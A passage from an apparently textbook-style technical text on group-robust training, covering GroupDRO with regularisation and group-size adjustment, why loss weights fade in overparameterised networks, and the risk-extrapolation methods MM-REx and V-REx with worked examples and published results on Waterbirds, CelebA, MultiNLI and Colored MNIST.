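When the training risk $\hat R_e$ is near zero for every group, the worst-group test risk is approximately the largest gap between test and training risk, and neither objective includes these gaps. They tend to be largest for small groups, where a network can memorise the few examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

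ERM and GroupDRO could still produce different networks, since many networks fit the same data. But nothing in GroupDRO's objective makes its network more likely to do well on small groups.

### Three ways of training

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and two larger datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities' faces, and gender is the spurious feature. The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences, words such as "never" and "nothing" are a strong sign of a contradiction. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest, entailments with a negation word, has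 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

They trained ResNet-50 on the images and the language model BERT on the sentences, both starting from pretrained weights. Standard training ran for 300 *epochs* (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then tried two kinds of regularisation. An *L2 penalty* adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. *Early stopping* ends training before the network fits all the training data. They stopped ResNet-50 after one epoch and BERT after three.

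The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | GroupDRO, training set | GroupDRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
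| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, GroupDRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI, as expected. With regularisation, its worst-group accuracy was much higher than ERM's on all three datasets. Its average test accuracy stayed close to ERM's, at 0.6 to 2.8 points lower in four of the five regularised comparisons and 0.9 points higher in the other.

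Regularisation without GroupDRO did not help, and on the image datasets it made ERM worse. A heavily penalised network can't fit every training example, and the average loss is lowest when its errors fall on small groups. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on the worst training group dropped to 35.7%. GroupDRO kept it at 97.5% under the same penalty.

The kind of regularisation also matters. For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and none beat having no penalty. In the image experiments, the strongly penalised runs also used a lower learning rate (100 times lower on Waterbirds and ten times lower on CelebA), so the results don't fully isolate the penalty's effect. ERM and GroupDRO shared settings in each row of the table, so comparing them is still fair.

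One result does not fit the argument. On Waterbirds under standard training, both networks classified every training image correctly, yet GroupDRO's worst-group test accuracy was 16.9 points higher. In a later comparison on the same dataset, Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error at one to two points per model, so the size of the test set can't explain the difference, although results may also vary between training runs. A network can classify every image correctly and still have a loss above zero, and the group weights affect how it reaches a perfect fit. The argument explains why GroupDRO can fail to help in a large network, but doesn't prove that it will always fail.

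### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the model generalised much worse on some groups than on others. On Waterbirds, the GroupDRO model's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from the training set to the test set for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. A model therefore needs a lower training loss on small groups than on large ones to do equally well on all groups at test time.

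Ideally, one would minimise the largest value of $\hat R_e+\delta_e$, but the gaps are unknown during training. Sagawa and colleagues estimate them from group size. For a fixed model, the average of $n$ independent losses typically misses the true risk by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Training makes the gap larger, because it picks a model that suits the sample, but many theoretical bounds on the gap still shrink at the same rate. Replacing $\delta_e$ with $C/\sqrt{n_e}$ gives the *group-adjusted* objective

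$$\min_\theta\max_e\Big\{\hat R_e(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_e}}\Big\},$$

where the user tunes the constant $C$. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. It adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 to that of the largest (3,498 images). If training makes the two adjusted losses equal, the smallest group's actual loss is about 0.23 lower.

The added terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they do not change each group's gradient, only how much weight the group gets. In ERM they would add a constant to the average loss and have no effect on training.

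Group adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where generalisation gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a $C$ overcorrects. At $C=4$, the small Waterbirds groups improved while the large ones got worse. The adjustment can't replace regularisation, because a network with zero loss on every training example still minimises the adjusted objective, at $C/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group.

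### Comparison with upweighting

Sagawa and colleagues also compared GroupDRO with *upweighting*, which gives every group the same fixed total weight. For each method they searched over penalty strengths and stopping times and kept the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The figures in brackets are standard errors from the limited size of the test sets:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
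|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the image datasets, upweighting achieved most of the improvement. GroupDRO's leads of 3.4 and 5.6 points over upweighting are at most about twice the sampling error, and GroupDRO also had the benefit of the size adjustment. On MultiNLI, upweighting was slightly worse than ERM and 12.9 points behind GroupDRO. It seems to have put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others. Its weights are fixed, so unlike GroupDRO's, they don't adjust to how easy a group is to fit.

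The Waterbirds results depend on an unusually helpful validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues balanced in the same way as the test set. With the training proportions, it would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land, and each image would have changed that group's accuracy by seven points. They acknowledge that this would have made tuning harder and noisier. The advantage is common in the field. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which proposes a simpler alternative to GroupDRO, notes that the methods it reviews were all tuned on validation sets with many minority examples.

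Tuning for average performance instead could easily select the wrong model. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ERM in high-dimensional regression has a trade-off between avoiding spurious features and low test loss on data like the training data.

### Why weights lose their effect

GroupDRO affects training only through its weights, so research on weighted training is a good test of the explanation. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs without regularisation they had no clear effect. The effect also faded when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with extreme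 weights this took over 100 epochs, and people usually train BERT on a new task for only three or four.

A small example shows how weights can fade. Suppose a classifier on a line has one negative training example at −1 and one positive example at 3. It gives a point $x$ the score $w(x-b)$, where $b$ is the boundary between the classes and $w$ sets how quickly confidence grows away from it. For confident correct predictions, the cross-entropy loss is close to an exponential. If the positive example has weight $q$, training therefore roughly minimises

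$$q\,e^{-w(3-b)}+e^{-w(b+1)},$$

and the best boundary for a given $w$ is

$$b=1-\frac{\ln q}{2w}.$$

Without weighting, the boundary is at 1, halfway between the examples. With $q=256$, it is at −0.39 when $w=2$, at 0.45 when $w=5$ and at 0.94 when $w=50$. Once both examples are on the correct side, raising $w$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising it and the boundary moves back towards the midpoint. In more dimensions, the corresponding limit for linear classifiers is the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

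An L2 penalty limits $w$, and early stopping ends training while $w$ is still small, so both preserve some of the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect in their networks but dropout did not. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit the size of the parameters. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect fades, including for weights that training itself adjusts.

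The result depends on the loss function. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), weights keep their effect under losses that fall as a power of the score, and so fall more slowly for confident predictions. If the loss in the example were one divided by the score for the correct class, a weight of 256 would put the boundary at −0.76 for every value of $w$.

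Byrd and Lipton also found an exception in a residual network (the family that includes ResNet-50), where the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when they removed batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside the network. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which may partly explain why GroupDRO helped on Waterbirds despite the perfect fit. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same network showed no gain on CelebA.

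Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied GroupDRO and every other method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at each step. In linear regression, each gradient step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is also a weighted sum of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits every label exactly, so all of these methods reach the same solution if they fit the training data. In a demonstration with six images of digits, ERM, upweighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

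The result extends to very wide networks trained with squared loss, which behave almost like linear models. A weak L2 penalty makes little difference to them. If the penalised network still reaches a training risk below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by an amount on the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the training fit noticeably. This agrees with the 2019 experiments, where the penalties that worked also brought training accuracy below 100%. But the theory doesn't cover early stopping, networks of ordinary width, or unregularised wide networks with a classification loss, so it doesn't rule out the gain on Waterbirds.

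*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) helps explain the role of early stopping. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on two digits with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without loss weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With loss weights, it improved on all four together and had largely learned them by step 70. In their simplified model, a network trained without loss weights learns to distinguish the common classes about $\sqrt{10}$ (roughly three) times as fast as the rare ones. Loss weights make the speeds nearly equal but don't change the final solution.

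### Model size and memorisation

If weights don't affect the final solution, we still need to explain why that solution does so badly on small groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes with small groups upweighted. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small residual network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Versions wide enough to fit the whole training set had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit every training image.

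One proposed explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. In Waterbirds, a network that uses only the background has to memorise the 240 images where the background is misleading. If a network that used only the bird failed to recognise 10% of the birds, it would have to memorise about 480 images. The background solution therefore needs less memorisation, although it is much worse for the rare groups.

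This explanation can be made precise in a linear version of the problem, where memorising an example requires larger parameters and training finds the smallest parameters that fit the data. If the majority is large enough and the spurious feature is sufficiently clear, the worst-group error of a very large model is at least two thirds. Simulations supported the explanation, since increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when the groups were the same size or the spurious feature was noisy enough. On CelebA and Waterbirds, removing examples from the large groups until all groups were the same size also reversed the harm from larger models.

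These experiments used upweighting. GroupDRO might behave somewhat differently, but the theory of weighted training suggests it would have the same problem once the model fits all the training data.

### Is the perfect fit itself the problem?

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) showed that sometimes no method can fit the training data perfectly and still ignore spurious features. The paper studies linear classifiers with more dimensions than training examples, trained on data from two environments. The inputs contain a core signal, which has the same relation to the label in every environment, and a spurious signal, whose strength and direction vary between environments.

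They proved that for some problems of this kind, any learning rule that separates the training data with a margin will almost certainly have an error rate of at least 50% in some possible environment. Classifiers that fit the data and ignore the spurious signal exist in these problems, but the training data don't contain enough information to distinguish them from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

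A two-stage method can succeed on the same problems. It first trains one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose two coefficients for combining the classifiers, under the constraint that positive examples must get the same average score in both environments. The second stage can't fit every example with only two coefficients, so the constraint affects the solution.

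In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, GroupDRO and V-REx both did better than ERM in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, both reached perfect training accuracy, and their robust accuracy fell to about the same level as ERM's. V-REx has the same weakness as GroupDRO because the differences in risk it penalises also vanish when every risk is zero.

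Wald and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Waterbirds with a fairness penalty meant to make the classifier miss waterbirds equally often on both backgrounds. In an ordinary linear classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit all the training images. In the two-stage method, it reduced the difference in miss rates by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

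The theorem proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO under standard training fit the training data perfectly and still reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group, which suggests that a perfect fit isn't always this harmful in practice.

### Pretrained models

Zhai and colleagues point out that in their theory the final solution depends on where training starts, so better pretraining might help even though reweighting the examples doesn't. The evidence suggests that pretraining helps but doesn't solve the problem. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ERM, pretrained models did much better on the worst group than models trained from scratch, and increasing model size generally didn't hurt worst-group performance. GroupDRO was still usually better than ERM. On MultiNLI, *AGRO* (2022) found that larger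 and better-pretrained models raised average and worst-group accuracy by similar amounts, so the gap between them didn't change.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy remains even with strong general-purpose features. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained with ERM on features from a large version of CLIP had an average accuracy of 97.6% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on CelebA, but a worst-group accuracy of only 65.9% and 28.3%.

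GroupDRO can still help in these settings, although recent results are uneven. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) trained a small pretrained network on CT scans with early stopping, and plain GroupDRO beat a weighted cross-entropy loss. Adding a penalty that keeps the group weights close to equal gave the best F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), 0.835 compared with 0.804 for the weighted loss. But a weaker penalty gave only 0.726, and this erratic pattern suggests that the results are noisy.

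*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that GroupDRO improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets but required more compute than ERM. It also suggests that a few minority examples may not represent their group well enough, which would limit how much any reweighting can help.

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine types of communication as groups. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard GroupDRO raised the F1 score for these types from 79.2 to 80.0 in the model with 70 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.7 to 2.1 points in the three smaller models (1 to 8 billion parameters). If size alone determined whether GroupDRO works, one would expect the opposite pattern.

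The predicted labels sometimes got worse even when the loss fell. In the 3-billion-parameter model, GroupDRO reduced the average validation loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, but the F1 score fell by 2.1 points.

Fodeh and colleagues also tested stronger weight decay, a close relative of the L2 penalty, on the same model. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed their range from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. They tried this only with their own variant of GroupDRO, which adds weight only to groups that stay difficult over many steps, so it isn't clear whether more weight decay would have made standard GroupDRO work in the smaller models.

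## V-REx: penalising differences in risk between environments

GroupDRO protects only against mixtures of the training groups. Suppose a feature points to the wrong label in 20% of the examples from one environment and 10% of those from another. In every mixture of the two, its error rate is between 10% and 20%, so GroupDRO gives no protection against a test environment where the rate is 90%. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to robust methods in general in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their example, a noise level is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and a robust model works well only for levels in between.

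Krueger and colleagues proposed *risk extrapolation* as a remedy, reasoning that if a model's risk hardly changes between training environments, it should also change little when the same kind of shift is several times larger.

### MM-REx

Their first method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), takes the GroupDRO objective and lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta)=\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m}\big[\lambda_1R_1(\theta)+\dots+\lambda_mR_m(\theta)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m=1\ \text{ and every }\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}.$$

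A weighted combination whose weights sum to one but may be negative is an *affine combination*.

The maximum has a simple closed form. First give every environment the smallest allowed weight, $\lambda_{\min}$. That accounts for $m\lambda_{\min}$ of the total and leaves $1-m\lambda_{\min}$ to hand out. Each unit of the remainder adds most where the risk is highest, so all of it goes to the worst environment:

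$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta).$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives GroupDRO, and $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ gives the plain average of the risks. For risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is $2.7-0.2-0.4=2.1$.

The objective also equals the largest risk plus $|\lambda_{\min}|$ times the sum of every environment's distance below it. In the example, this is $0.9+0.7+0.5$, again 2.1. MM-REx with a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ is therefore GroupDRO with an added penalty on differences between the risks. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, the penalty on any difference grows without bound.

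### Negative probabilities

Risk is linear in the probabilities of the examples, so an affine combination of risks equals the risk on the same affine combination of distributions. The combined probabilities still sum to one, but some can be negative. If an input has probability 0.1 in environment A and 0.4 in environment B, weights of 2 and −1 give it a probability of −0.2.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with two independent yes-or-no features. In four training environments, the features are present at rates of (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9). With $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, one of the extreme combinations gives the first environment a weight of 2.5 and each of the others −0.5. The first feature then has a rate of 0.2, but the second has an impossible rate of −0.7. Extrapolation stops producing valid distributions soonest in the directions where the training environments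 differ most.

If two environments share no inputs, such as one of photographs and one of sketches, every extrapolation beyond them produces negative probabilities. The MM-REx objective is still well defined in that case, but we can interpret it only as a penalty on unequal risks, and no longer as protection against a set of possible test distributions.

Negative weights can also make the extrapolated risks non-convex, even when each environment's risk is convex, because a convex function minus another convex function need not be convex. The convergence guarantee for GroupDRO carries over only when the extrapolated risks are convex.

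### V-REx

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) drops the maximum and penalises the variance of the risks directly:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m(R_e-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the risks and $\beta\ge0$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0$ this is ERM, provided the environments are the same size. As $\beta$ grows, equal risks matter more and low risks matter less.

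The link to MM-REx is clearest with two environments, where the objectives reduce to

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}=\bar R+\big(\tfrac12-\lambda_{\min}\big)\,|R_1-R_2|,\qquad \tfrac12R_{\text{V-REx}}=\bar R+\tfrac{\beta}{8}\,(R_1-R_2)^2.$$

With two environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between their risks, and V-REx penalises the squared difference. The absolute difference has a kink where the risks are equal, so its gradient changes abruptly there. The squared difference is smooth, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is why V-REx trained more stably and worked better in their experiments.

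With more than two environments, the match is looser. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, showed that for any model, MM-REx equals the mean risk plus some multiple of the standard deviation of the risks. On this basis, they call the two objectives equivalent and propose penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance. But the multiple depends on the pattern of the risks. With three environments, it ranges from 0.71 times $1-3\lambda_{\min}$, when two environments tie for the highest risk, to 1.41 times $1-3\lambda_{\min}$, when two tie for the lowest. The two objectives can therefore rank models differently unless there are exactly two environments.

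### How the penalty changes the gradient

The gradient of the variance is

$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}=\frac2m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)(\nabla R_e-\nabla\bar R)=\frac2m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)\,\nabla R_e,$$

where $\nabla\bar R$ drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Adding the gradient of the summed risks gives

$$\nabla R_{\text{V-REx}}=\sum_e w_e\nabla R_e,\qquad w_e=1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R).$$

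V-REx is thus another way of reweighting the environments at each step. For risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5. With $\beta=10$, the weights are about −1.0, 0.33 and 3.67. They always sum to $m$, so dividing by $m$ turns them into an affine combination that one can compare with the other objectives:

| Objective | Weight at risk 0.2 | Weight at risk 0.4 | Weight at risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
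| Average of the risks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GroupDRO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| V-REx, $\beta=10$ | −0.33 | 0.11 | 1.22 |

A negative weight turns gradient descent into gradient ascent, so V-REx pushes up the risk of the environment where the model does best. That risk may still fall in a given step, because the environments share parameters and the other gradients can outweigh this one. GroupDRO's weights cannot go below zero, so it raises a low risk only as a side effect of lowering a higher one.

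An environment's weight turns negative when its risk is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean. In the example, the cut-off is 0.35, so a risk of 0.2 gives a negative weight and a risk of 0.4 does not. With two environments and $\beta=10{,}000$, the weight is negative for any risk more than 0.0001 below the mean.

Penalising differences in risk can make a model worse in one training environment without making it better in any other. Compare a model with risks of 0.1 and 0.3 to one with a risk of 0.3 in both environments. V-REx selects the second once $\beta$ exceeds 20, and MM-REx selects it for any negative $\lambda_{\min}$. The only reason to prefer the second model is extrapolation. If the shift from the first environment to the second were repeated, the first model's risk could reach $2\times0.3-0.1=0.5$. But if the first environment is simply easier to predict, accepting a higher risk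 there gains nothing.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which such a sacrifice helps. Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Images of 0 to 4 get the label 0 and images of 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Images with label 1 then get the colour red and images with label 0 get green, but each image has a chance of getting the wrong colour. That probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

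A classifier could use the colour alone or the digit's shape alone. Their error rates are:

| Feature | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If these error rates are the risks and these two classifiers are the only options, ERM selects colour because its average risk is lower (0.15 against 0.25). GroupDRO also selects colour because its worst-case risk is lower (0.2 against 0.25). Shape has a higher risk in both training environments, so no mixture of them would make it the better choice.

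The MM-REx objective is $0.2(1-2\lambda_{\min})+0.3\lambda_{\min}=0.2-0.1\lambda_{\min}$ for colour and a constant 0.25 for shape, so MM-REx selects shape when $\lambda_{\min}<-0.5$. Colour has a total risk of 0.3 and a variance of $0.05^2=0.0025$, while shape has a total risk of 0.5 and no variance. V-REx therefore selects shape when $0.3+0.0025\beta>0.5$, or $\beta>80$.

The test environment is an exact extrapolation of the two training environments. The environments differ only in how often the colour is wrong, and $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$, so the test distribution is the affine combination of the training distributions with weights 8 and −7. All its probabilities are valid. They would stay valid up to weights of 9 and −8, where the colour is always wrong, and beyond that some would be negative. Few real shifts are likely to lie so exactly on a straight line through the training environments.

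These thresholds are also hard to guess in advance. For their standard-deviation version, Xie and colleagues suggest choosing the multiplier by treating the objective as an upper confidence bound on the average risk over all environments. For a 97.5% bound, the multiplier is $1.96/\sqrt m$, or about 1.39 for two environments. In Colored MNIST, predicting from colour gives risks with a standard deviation of 0.05, so selecting shape takes a multiplier above 2. The rule's multiplier is too small and would select colour. That choice is sensible if new environments come from the same source as the training ones, but it fails here because the test environment is far more extreme than those used in training.

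### Classifiers that use both features

A real classifier can use both colour and shape. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a simplified version of the problem in which the model receives two values, one for the label the shape suggests and one for the label the colour suggests. The labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. They calculated that when the two features agree, ERM predicts 0.89 in the direction of the label they both suggest. When the features conflict, it predicts 0.31 in the colour's direction. The colour therefore decides every label, and the shape only affects how confident the prediction is.

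One can work out the other methods' solutions in the same setting. Each is the best predictor for some environment on the line through the two training environments, so a single number, the colour's error rate in that environment, describes it:

| Method | Colour's error rate | Prediction when features agree | Prediction when they conflict | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.985 |
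| GroupDRO | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.14 | 0.83 |
| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, or V-REx, $\beta=62.5$ | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |
| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}\le-3$, or V-REx as $\beta\to\infty$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

A positive prediction follows the shape and a negative one follows the colour. GroupDRO goes no further than the worse training environment. MM-REx and V-REx go beyond it, and in the limit they return the best predictor for an environment where colour carries no information. That predictor ignores colour, so its risk is the same in every environment. A moderate penalty is enough to select the right label, but removing all reliance on colour requires a much stronger one.

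Equal risks alone do not lead to this solution. A model that always guesses also has equal risks, and only the first term of the objective rules it out. Xie and colleagues showed this by training networks to have about the same risk in both environments while raising that risk from 0.5 to 5,000 instead of minimising it. The networks ignored the digit. At one stage of training they predicted the label associated with the colour, and at a later stage they predicted the opposite label.

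### Results on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues trained small networks on the full image task. Besides ERM and GroupDRO, they compared their methods with *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), for which Arjovsky and colleagues had created the dataset. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Its practical version penalises each environment according to how quickly its risk would change if one rescaled the model's outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the variation between runs:

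| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

As expected from the arithmetic, ERM and GroupDRO did well in training and far worse than chance at test, because they relied on colour. V-REx, MM-REx and IRM lost about 16 points of training accuracy, but their test accuracy was within seven points of that of the greyscale network, which never saw the colours. The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%. The differences among V-REx, MM-REx and IRM are small compared with the variation between runs.

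The three higher scores benefited from tuning on the test data. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. They chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) report in *Fishr* that the search covered 50 combinations, and that the chosen one had a penalty weight of about 91,257, switched on after 190 of 501 epochs. V-REx and MM-REx used the same settings with a different penalty, so they also benefited from this tuning, without a separate search.

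Tuning can't explain the whole difference, since ERM would favour colour with any reasonable settings. But the scores of 66% to 69% are what these methods can reach when the person tuning them already knows the answer. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random for a squared-error version of the task, IRM still clearly beat ERM on test loss. However, the IRM network with the best training objective had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero.

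Krueger and colleagues also varied $\beta$. The network trained with $\beta=100$ had the lowest worst-case training risk, so it was the best of these networks by GroupDRO's criterion. Larger values raised the training risks and made accuracy more even across test environments with different colour error rates. The useful range of $\beta$ for real networks trained with the cross-entropy loss was therefore well above the value of 80 from the error-rate calculation.

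### Shifts in the inputs

In Colored MNIST, the mix of digits is the same in every environment. Real environments usually differ in their inputs as well, which should give V-REx an advantage over IRM. If only the frequency of different inputs changes, the relationship between inputs and labels is already stable, so IRM's condition gives no reason to prefer one accurate predictor over another. But if the model does badly on some kinds of input, its risk can still differ between environments, and V-REx penalises that difference.

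Krueger and colleagues give a small example of how equalising risks can help, in which some items are "costly" and the rest "cheap". To add numbers to it, suppose the model cannot distinguish the items and predicts "costly" with probability $p$. A false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed costly item has a loss of 4, so if a share $q$ of the items is costly, the risk is $p(1-q)+4(1-p)q$. Suppose the share is 0.3 in one training environment and 0.4 in the other. Always predicting "costly" gives risks of 0.7 and 0.6, and both ERM and GroupDRO select it. At $p=0.8$ the risk is 0.8 for every $q$, so risk extrapolation selects that instead. Its risk is higher than that of always predicting "costly" in both training environments and in any test environment with more than 20% costly items, but lower if all the items are cheap (0.8 rather than 1.0).

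To test this on images, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST. In the first, the share of low digits (0 to 4) differed between the training environments. In the second, they removed the digits 0 and 5 and varied how common 1, 2, 6 and 7 were. In the third, they used two versions each of red and green and varied which version was common. A number from 0 to 0.5 set how much the environments differed, with 0 meaning no overlap. With the original settings, V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three variants.

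Those settings might have been poor choices for IRM, so they also tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of shift. When the difference between environments was large, no combination brought IRM above chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials in the first variant, 23.7% in the second and 2.0% in the third. This supports the claim that V-REx can handle shifts that IRM can't, although most settings failed for both methods.

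At the other end of the range, more settings worked for IRM than for V-REx. Krueger and colleagues counted a run as a success only if its training accuracy was also higher than its test accuracy, because higher test accuracy usually means that the network has learned to predict the opposite of the colour. V-REx produced more of these reversed solutions, which score well in this test environment but would fail in the training environments.

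### Control tasks

In the same paper, Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They used tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, and added noise to what the agent observed about the robot's state. They also added a noise-free copy of one or two of the state's values, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test environment. As part of its training, the agent predicted its next three rewards. The noise-free copy was more useful for this than the noisy original, but its relationship to the reward changed with the multiplier.

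The researchers chose the penalty's strength and starting time on one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and used the same values on two others, a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. Over ten runs on each of these two, V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. This comparison is fairer than the one on Colored MNIST in one respect, because the settings came from a different task. But it covers only two tasks, and they again built in both the spurious feature and the direction of its shift.

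### When to apply the penalty

V-REx is very sensitive to when the penalty becomes strong. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training with a weak penalty for about 100 epochs and then raising it sharply. They suggest that the network first has to learn features that predict the label, and the penalty can then select the stable ones. A strong penalty at the start favours a constant prediction, which has the same risk in every environment and requires no features.

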